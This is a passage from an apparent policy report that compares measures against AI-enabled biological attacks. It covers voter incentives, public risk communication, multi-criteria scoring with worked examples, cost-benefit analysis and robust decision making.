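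A brochure is cheap, but it would be hard to justify on the basis of AI-enabled threats alone. Sending one to 28 million British households every five years, at an assumed £0.50 each, would cost £14 million a time, or about $3.7 million a year. On the earlier figures, a 0.2% yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 800 people in Britain is an expected loss of $16 million a year. The brochure would therefore have to prevent nearly a quarter of those deaths to pay for itself. Advice to keep some food at home might help people isolate, but it is unlikely to prevent that many deaths. Floods, power cuts and natural epidemics are better reasons to send it.

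### Voters reward relief more than prevention

The second aim, winning support for other measures, is difficult because voters don't see the harm that successful prevention averts. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American presidential election returns with records of natural disasters and federal spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness.

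Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. If this is roughly right, politicians had an electoral reason to neglect one of the better investments available to them. The figure comes from natural disasters, which happen often enough for researchers to measure the damage, so it may not hold for biodefence.

Later research suggests that voters may not simply be short-sighted. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied county-level results in presidential and gubernatorial elections from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished leaders for severe weather damage, which leaders cannot control, but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, a theoretical paper, argues that even punishing leaders for uncontrollable events can be rational, because voters can learn from a disaster how competent a leader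 is. On this view, voters may reward relief but ignore preparedness because relief is the only one of the two they can observe and judge.

A minister faces much the same incentive under either explanation. Preparedness might help a minister politically by improving the response to an attack, but only if the attack comes while the minister is in office. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, the chance of a large human-caused epidemic during a four-year term is about 1.2%. A publicity campaign will not change much if voters do not care about the future, but if they care and can't see what the government has done, the government could publish audit results or stage public exercises that let people judge its work.

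These findings suggest that, of the four options, costly testing will have the least political support, because its results are technical and a trial that finds little danger looks like a waste of money. Wastewater monitoring should do better if officials publicise the natural outbreaks it detects. BioWatch is an exception, because politicians have kept it going out of fear of blame rather than hope of reward. Most voters don't notice order screening either, but it costs taxpayers so little that its survival depends more on suppliers and universities than on voters.

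Collaboration with companies brings announcements, investment and the promise of new medicines, so a minister can claim credit long before anyone knows whether it has reduced the threat. This is a reason to be suspicious of a partnership's popularity. Awareness campaigns are visible too, but they are a form of preparedness, so Healy and Malhotra's result gives no reason to expect them to win votes.

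This involves some guesswork, because voters are less familiar with AI-enabled attacks than with storms. Polls do not yet settle the matter. NBC's exit poll of November 2026 asked about AI and data centres together, so it cannot show how many people were thinking about biological weapons or whether they would pay more tax to prevent an attack.

### Saying too much and saying too little

Officials who exaggerate how easy a biological attack would be can encourage one. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leading figure in al-Qaeda's circle, wrote in a memo that his side had become interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make. A reporter later found the memo on a computer in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri's group did not succeed in using such a weapon.

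The public rarely needs the details that would help an attacker. A household can store food without knowing which agent someone might use, and a voter can judge a screening law without learning how a buyer might evade it. Officials can explain that the risk exists, how large they think it is and what they are doing about it, and share methods only with people who need them for their work. They should also mention the obstacles an attacker would face, because this makes an attack sound less attractive and, judging by the laboratory trial, is accurate.

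Repeated warnings lose their effect. From 2002 the United States used a colour-coded scale for the terrorist threat, and in nine years the national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours. People had no reason to pay attention to a constant warning. Alerts in the system that replaced it in 2011 have an expiry date, so officials have to decide whether a warning is still justified. Warnings about AI would benefit from the same rule, because a new model appears every few weeks and each could prompt another warning.

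Staying silent about doubts is also risky, and it hurt the 1976 campaign despite all the publicity. Ford said his experts were unanimous, but on the evening of his announcement CBS reported that some doctors and public health officials thought the programme premature and were afraid to say so openly. The network's journalists distrusted the programme from then on. Ford was probably sincere, since he had asked for objections and heard none, but he did not need to claim unanimity, and such a claim is easy to disprove.

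The same could happen with AI. If officials announce that a model is safe and a tester's doubts later leak, people may stop believing the next announcement even if it is correct. The loss of trust would be worse after an attack, when everyone would ask what the government had known. The American testing centre's decision to stop publishing its findings, and the White House's decision to keep its testing framework secret, would then look much worse. A government that had published its estimate of the risk, including how unsure it was, could at least show that it had not misled anyone.

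## Scoring the options on several criteria at once

Governments have to weigh more than political support. Order screening is cheap and well supported, but the American policy will have taken 29 months to reach full force. Company agreements were quicker, but companies can abandon them. A ministry that wants to rank such different measures needs a way to compare them. Some researchers have published shortlists, and others have used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which means openly scoring every option on several criteria, weighting the criteria and adding up the results.

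### Two published shortlists

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, a RAND working paper, collected proposals from earlier reports, most of which had covered only one measure or a few. They matched the proposals to the steps of an AI-enabled attack and rated them on projected feasibility and impact. The journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), recommends seven strategies, which contain twelve separate measures:

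- removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, which accounts for five of the twelve;
- filtering what people ask biological AI tools to do and what the tools produce;
- building AI agents that work on biosecurity;
- paying people who find and report safety faults;
- enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment;
- improving biosurveillance and the ability to trace an attack to its source;
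- checking the digital records behind a design before anyone makes the DNA.

The abstract names feasibility and impact as the criteria and doesn't mention cost, speed or politics. All three could count towards feasibility, but then a cheap measure that takes five years would get much the same single rating as a quick one that voters dislike. A minister facing an election or a budget cut would want to know how the two differ.

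In *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August, RAND (2026) instead chose nine measures for how they work together. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of products and customers. Three more aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing and rapid response to outbreaks, and two detect misuse by monitoring AI models and sharing warning signs. RAND's announcement doesn't score the measures on time or politics, but in it RAND cautions that some will take years to build and that several will lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

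RAND also narrowed the threat before choosing. On RAND's podcast in October, the host described the report's focus as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Steph Guerra, the lead author, put confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about seven million, so the strategy is aimed at epidemics that would kill at least 70 million people. Under that definition, a measure would earn little credit for working well against small attacks.

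The burden on honest researchers matters in this strategy too. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that restricting open biological data could slow science. To address this, Guerra proposes tiered access, which would keep most data open and limit the most dangerous datasets to legitimate scientists.

Both lists include checks before synthesis, biosurveillance and tracing. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua worked on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither list includes laboratory trials or public campaigns as a separate strategy, and neither shows which measure a government should drop first if the money runs out.

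### How American researchers scored animal and plant diseases

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) ranks options, and American government scientists have tried it on a related problem. The Department of Agriculture keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens that laboratories may hold only under strict security rules because someone could use them to attack farming. The department has to review the list every two years and used to rely on experts' judgment alone.

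Pillai, West and colleagues (2023), in *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework*, scored 41 animal pathogens, 24 on the list and 17 off it. They scored each from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning most concern, on 21 criteria such as how easily a disease spreads between farms, whether a vaccine exists and how much an outbreak would cost. They averaged some related scores, which left 13, and asked experts to give each a weight of 1, 2 or 3. They then multiplied each score by its weight, added the results and divided by the highest possible total, and repeated the calculation with equal weights.

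Listed pathogens mostly scored higher than unlisted ones, but the total scores had no clear gap at which to set a cut-off. The researchers therefore set cut-offs with the experts' help, using one score for how easily someone could carry out an attack and another for its consequences.

| Weights | Listed pathogens below the cut-offs | Unlisted pathogens above them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 24 | 4 of 17 |
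| Set by experts | 6 of 24 | None |

The experts' weights reproduced the existing list better, but the researchers also changed the cut-offs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights alone. Matching the list is also a poor test of a method meant to check whether the list is right, especially when the experts already know what is on it.

Pillai and colleagues checked the result with a logic tree, which rules out any pathogen that falls below a minimum on even one criterion. The tree ruled out the same six listed pathogens. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods used the same fact sheets and many of the same scores, so an error in those would have affected both.

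A companion study of 16 plant pathogens, by Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2023), found that one of the seven on the list did not belong there. It also acknowledges that experts who suggested changing a score often knew how the change would affect the result. The researchers left for later work the statistical and sensitivity analysis that would have shown how much this mattered.

The government then removed five pathogens from the list, effective 16 January 2025. All five had scored as candidates for removal, as had two that stayed. It's hard to tell how much the scoring contributed. The department had asked the public about removing the same seven in March 2020, three years before the studies appeared, but its advisory committee had been looking for better methods since 2018.

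A scoring exercise can weigh only the criteria it includes, and the 13 scored here left out one of the main reasons for the decision. APHIS, the department's animal and plant health service, explains in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) that strict rules had held back research on vaccines for brucellosis, a livestock disease. Three of the five pathogens cause brucellosis, and 44 public comments supported removing all three.

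### Building a score

The same method can compare policies. The British government's *Multi-criteria analysis: a manual* (2009) describes a version that uses scores from 0 to 100.

Officials first list the options and the criteria. Here the options are order screening, company agreements, a large testing programme and a public awareness campaign. Four criteria apply to all of them: risk removed, cost, speed and political safety (the opposite of political risk). A higher score is always better, so a cheap option scores high on cost.

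For each criterion, the worst option on the list gets 0 and the best gets 100. The others get proportional scores in between. All the scores here are invented.

| Option | Risk removed | Cost | Speed | Political safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order screening | 100 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Company agreements | 60 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Testing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Public awareness | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

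Next come the weights, which add up to 1. An option's total is

total = sum of (weight × score).

With equal weights of 0.25, company agreements score 0.25 × (60 + 90 + 100 + 100) = 87.5, screening 62.5, awareness 45 and testing 22.5. If officials instead put 0.7 on risk removed and 0.1 on each of the other criteria, screening overtakes agreements, with 70 + 7 + 2 + 6 = 85 against 42 + 9 + 10 + 10 = 71, even though the scores on each criterion are unchanged.

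Sensitivity analysis means changing the weights or scores step by step to see whether, and where, the order of the options changes. In this table, the other three criteria share equally the weight not given to "risk removed".

| Weight on risk removed | Screening | Agreements | Testing | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 0.40 | 70 | 82 | 26 | 36 |
| 0.54 | 77 | 77 | 29 | 28 |
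| 0.70 | 85 | 71 | 33 | 18 |

Screening overtakes agreements at a weight of about 0.54. Ministers only need to agree on whether the weight should be above or below that point.

Agreements score higher than testing on all four criteria, so they rank above it whatever the weights, and testing never comes first. This is the most reliable kind of result a scoring exercise can produce, provided the scores are right.

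### What the weights commit a government to

A criterion's general importance has little to do with how much it should count in a particular choice. Cost is important, but if every option costs between £10 million and £12 million a year, it should hardly affect the decision. Yet most people, asked to weight the criteria, would say how important each one is in general, and the experts in the agricultural studies did roughly that.

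Swing weights avoid this problem. Officials imagine an option that scores worst on every criterion and choose which criterion they would most like to move from worst to best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and they score the other swings relative to it. If they give risk removed 100, speed 40, and cost and political safety 30 each, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Agreements would then lead by 78.5 to 73.5.

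Each pair of weights also implies a price, which officials can check. If the most expensive option in the example costs £105 million a year and the cheapest £5 million, one point on the cost scale is worth £1 million. If screening lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, and awareness doesn't lower it at all, one point on the risk scale is worth 0.001 percentage points, or one expected death a year.

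With equal weights, a point on one scale is worth a point on the other, which implies that the government would pay £1 million to prevent a death. That is well below the $10 million used in the earlier break-even sums. Weights of 0.7 on risk removed and 0.1 on cost imply that it would pay £7 million, which is close to the break-even figure. The swing weights in the last example imply about £3.3 million per death prevented.

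In this example, equal weights imply a monetary value for a life that is about a seventh of what officials would probably defend in public. A committee that can't agree on weights will be tempted to use equal ones because they look neutral. A ministry should work out the value its weights imply before it publishes a ranking, because somebody else will do so afterwards.

### Popular measures that protect nobody

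A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. This is often reasonable, since most people would accept a slightly slower measure to save a lot of money, but it is less reasonable when the low score is for protection.

The example could include a fifth option, doing nothing. It removes no risk, costs nothing and takes no time, so it would score 0, 100 and 100 on those criteria. It could get 80 for political safety, since few people notice a decision not to act. With equal weights its total would be 70, placing it second, behind company agreements and ahead of order screening, testing and awareness.

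A minimum score fixes this. If an option must score at least 30 on risk removed, doing nothing and public awareness drop out before anyone adds up the scores. The agricultural researchers' logic tree works the same way.

Minimum scores can rule out good options, however. If officials required at least 30 on all four criteria, screening, which removes the most risk, would fail because it scores 20 on speed, and only company agreements would be left. A minimum makes sense only where falling below it really would disqualify an option, for example because a court would strike the measure down. Taking an extra year usually isn't enough reason to reject a measure.

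It's also debatable whether political safety should be traded against lives at all. Civil servants may not want to record that they accepted more expected deaths in exchange for less political opposition. But ministers make that trade whether or not anyone records it, and a measure that the next government repeals protects few people. One solution is to exclude measures that have no realistic chance of surviving politically, then choose among the rest using only the other criteria.

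### How much the attack probability matters

Screening's score of 100 for risk removed means only that it removes more risk than the other three options. The scores would be the same whether all four removed a great deal of risk or almost none.

The weights therefore have to reflect the size of the risk. A weight of 0.7 on risk removed, against 0.1 on each of the other criteria, treats the swing on risk removed as seven times as valuable as each of the others. If attacks turn out to be half as likely as officials thought, the same measures prevent half as many deaths, and the swing is worth three and a half times as much as each of the others. Its weight then falls to 0.54, where screening and agreements tie. If attacks are less likely still, agreements score higher.

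A factor of two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts, since the upper quartile in the second survey was at least 200 times the lower. So scoring can't establish which of these two options should rank higher, and officials who report 85 against 71 as a clear win hide the largest source of uncertainty. They would do better to report the range of probabilities over which each option ranks first.

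The ranking also depends on individual scores that are uncertain. With the 0.7 weight, screening loses its lead if its score for risk removed falls from 100 to 80, which could easily happen if many private buyers stayed outside the system.

How officials fill gaps in the data can also skew the result. In the animal study, the researchers typically used the worst reasonable value when published figures varied, and borrowed data from similar organisms when there were no figures. They found that these assumptions sometimes raised a pathogen's score artificially. A government that scored AI risks this way would spend the most on the risks it understood least. That might be wise for a while, but the scores should show which numbers rest on evidence and which on cautious assumptions. Officials can also use the gaps to decide what research to fund next.

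People can also skew the scores deliberately. An official from the department that runs a programme has a reason to score it generously, and so does a company that has signed an agreement. This would be harder if one group set the weights and another gave the scores, before either had seen the totals. The plant study did not separate its experts in this way.

### Attackers who change their plans

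In 2008 the United States learned that a risk calculation could look careful and still be badly wrong. The Department of Homeland Security had completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, ranking 28 biological agents, one of them engineered, to guide spending on biodefence. Dozens of experts had estimated the probability of each step in many possible attacks, starting with the decision to attack. Computer models then estimated the casualties.

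The department asked a committee of the National Research Council to review the work. Five of its members summarised the findings in Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Their main complaint was that the assessment gave fixed probabilities to the choice of target and agent, as if attacks were random events like earthquakes, although a terrorist looks at the defences and picks whatever still works.

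Suppose attackers can choose between two routes, one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. Experts guess that 60% of attackers will take the first route and 40% the second, so the estimated success rate is 26%. If the government closes the first route, the calculation counts only the 40% who take the second, and the estimated success rate falls to 8%, a cut of more than two-thirds. But attackers who know which route works better would all take the first, then switch to the second when the first closes. Their success rate would fall from 30% to 20%, a cut of only a third.

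Parnell and colleagues also argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes any attack look negligible, and that the method would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001. This point is weaker, because adding up all the scenarios can still give a large total even if each detailed scenario is unlikely. Keeping the probabilities fixed while the defences change is the more serious mistake.

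The committee also criticised the models of how disease spreads because they needed figures that nobody had measured for any agent on the list, which made the results look far more precise than they were. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) refers to mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. The tool ranked dangers but was little help to a government choosing among measures, because users could not easily test how a new defence would change the risk.

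The department replied in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* that it greatly valued the review and would incorporate credible and substantiated input. It had already prepared a second assessment by then, but Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in it would alter the committee's verdict.

The committee wanted models that start from attackers' goals and work out their best move against each defence. This is a clear improvement, but it assumes that attackers are well informed and clear-headed. Real attackers may not be, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

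A simple scoring table has the same flaw as the 2006 assessment, because it gives each measure one fixed score for risk removed. Officials can reduce the problem by estimating how much risk a measure would remove once attackers know about it, and by scoring different types of attacker separately. RAND suggests that losing access to materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a well-funded group or a state can find another way and is more likely to be deterred by higher costs or the chance of getting caught. A measure might score 90 against a lone individual and 20 against a well-funded group or a state, and the average of 55 would be inaccurate for both.

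### Scoring packages instead of single measures

A government can adopt several of these measures at once. Britain can sign agreements with AI companies and also require suppliers to screen orders. It makes more sense to score packages of measures, known in decision analysis as portfolios, than to rank the measures individually as if the government had to pick one.

Suppose screening alone stops 50% of attempts and company agreements alone stop 30%. If the two work independently, 35% of attempts get past both (0.5 × 0.7), so the package stops 65% rather than the 80% you would get by adding the two figures.

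Testing is the clearest example of how single scores mislead. The earlier value-of-information calculation showed that a test is useful only if it improves another decision, so its benefit appears under whatever measure it improves. In the scoring table, testing scores lower than agreements on every criterion, and a committee that followed the table would cancel it.

Suppose that testing lets agreements stop 40% of attempts instead of 30%. The costs below follow from the scores in the example.

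| Package | Attempts stopped | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 30% | £15 million |
| Screening | 50% | £35 million |
| Agreements and screening | 65% | £50 million |
| Agreements, screening and testing | 70% | £155 million |

Testing adds five percentage points. If the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.2%, that prevents ten expected deaths a year, worth £70 million at £7 million each. The £105 million programme in the example costs more than that, but two trials a year like the one in 2025 would cost less than £3 million. Even if they added only a tenth as much, they would be worth more than twice their cost. The table of scores could not have shown this, because it compared testing with the alternatives rather than measuring what testing adds to them.

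To score packages, officials have to know which measures rely on others. Some of this information comes from a January 2026 workshop in Washington, where 22 participants worked in small teams to develop measures and noted what each depended on, how it might fail and what it would sacrifice (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*). Public awareness might also score higher as part of a package. Alone it scores 0 for risk removed, but an alert that leads suppliers to report strange orders makes screening work better.

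The drawback is the number of combinations. Four measures make 16 possible packages, including the one with no measures, and RAND's nine make 512, which is too many to score by hand. Officials can start with a few sensible packages and check how the scores change when they add or remove one measure.

### When plain cost-benefit analysis is better

Cost-benefit analysis converts everything into money to test whether the benefits exceed the costs. Its great advantage over MCDA is that the result means something on its own. A finance ministry can see from screening's MCDA total of 85 that it beat the other options on the list, but not whether it is worth £35 million.

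It also handles speed and politics more naturally, since they matter mostly because they change how much protection people get. Over five years, a measure that takes two years to start gives three years of protection. One with a 20% chance of early repeal gives, on average, about four-fifths of its planned protection. If officials have already allowed for delay or repeal when judging how much risk a measure removes, scoring speed and political safety as separate criteria counts them twice.

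In the example, screening prevents 100 expected deaths a year once it works, worth £700 million. Agreements prevent 60, worth £420 million. Suppose screening takes two years of a five-year period to start and has an 80% chance of lasting, while agreements take six months and have a 95% chance. Treating any repeal as if it came at the start, and charging the full cost every year, gives average yearly net benefits of:

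- screening: £700 million × 0.6 × 0.8 − £35 million = £301 million;
- agreements: £420 million × 0.9 × 0.95 − £15 million = £344 million.

Agreements rank first, but screening would overtake them if it started working within about 19 months. Officials are therefore much more likely to make progress by discussing how to speed up the screening rule than by debating whether speed deserves a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Both measures are worth far more than they cost, so a government that counts deaths everywhere should adopt both and not worry much about which comes first.

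But cost-benefit analysis needs figures for the chance of an attack, the number of deaths and the value of a life, and a wrong estimate in pounds is no more useful than a wrong score. The net benefits calculated above would be negative if the government counted only British deaths. Agencies often can't put a monetary value on benefits even when they have to do the analysis. American executive orders required a cost-benefit analysis for the change to the select agent list, but APHIS described the main benefits in words, such as more vaccine research and cheaper shipping between laboratories.

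Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is more useful than cost-benefit analysis for weighing cost, speed and political risk together, and for getting people to say exactly where they disagree. Officials could use it to narrow a long list of options and find the real disputes, then use cost-benefit analysis on the few packages that remain.

### Choosing a plan that works in several futures

Both methods still need some view of how likely an attack is. Robust decision making tries to do without a single best guess. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run each plan through many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They then change the plan to cover those failures and run it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan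 for any of them.

A full exercise may use thousands of futures, but four are enough to show the idea. In the first, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.005%, the lower quartile in the second forecasting survey. In the other three, it is 0.2%. In the second, both measures work as planned. In the third, attackers move to open AI models, and company agreements stop only 10% of attempts. In the fourth, attackers find sellers who don't screen, and screening stops only 10%. The table gives net benefits in millions of pounds a year. The figures again include deaths worldwide, but this time leave out delays and repeals.

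| Plan | Tiny risk | Both measures work | Attackers use open models | Attackers avoid screening | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 860 |
| Agreements | −5 | 405 | 125 | 405 | 595 |
| Screening | −18 | 665 | 665 | 105 | 363 |
| Both | −27 | 860 | 720 | 468 | 27 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. The regret from relying on agreements alone could be £595 million a year, if attackers turned to open models. The regret from adopting both measures is never more than £27 million, and it reaches that figure only if the threat turns out to be tiny. The government can therefore choose both measures without settling how likely an attack is or which safeguard will fail.

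Adding the £105 million testing programme would raise the largest regret to about £130 million, because the money would be wasted if the risk was tiny, so this reasoning doesn't justify buying every option.

The weak point is the choice of futures. An analyst can argue for a bigger budget by including a future with a terrible epidemic, or for a smaller one by leaving it out. Judging options by their largest regret gives the most extreme future the most influence, even if hardly anyone believes it will happen. The list of futures therefore needs outside criticism as much as a set of weights does. RAND's Sella Nevo says the August strategy "is designed to be robust across a range of future possibilities". The claim is plausible for nine measures that act at different stages, but a government should still ask which futures the researchers tested and where the strategy did worst.

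Governments can also change their plans as they learn more. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* summarises a workshop on AI and biosecurity whose participants recommended picking measurable indicators and agreeing beforehand what to do if one crosses a threshold. This would let governments act in time even when they can't calculate the full risk. A government could start with agreements and screening, and commit to a large testing programme only if a small trial showed that AI had begun to help novices much more than it did in 2025. The officials of 1976 had no such trigger, and carried on with mass vaccination after months without a new case.
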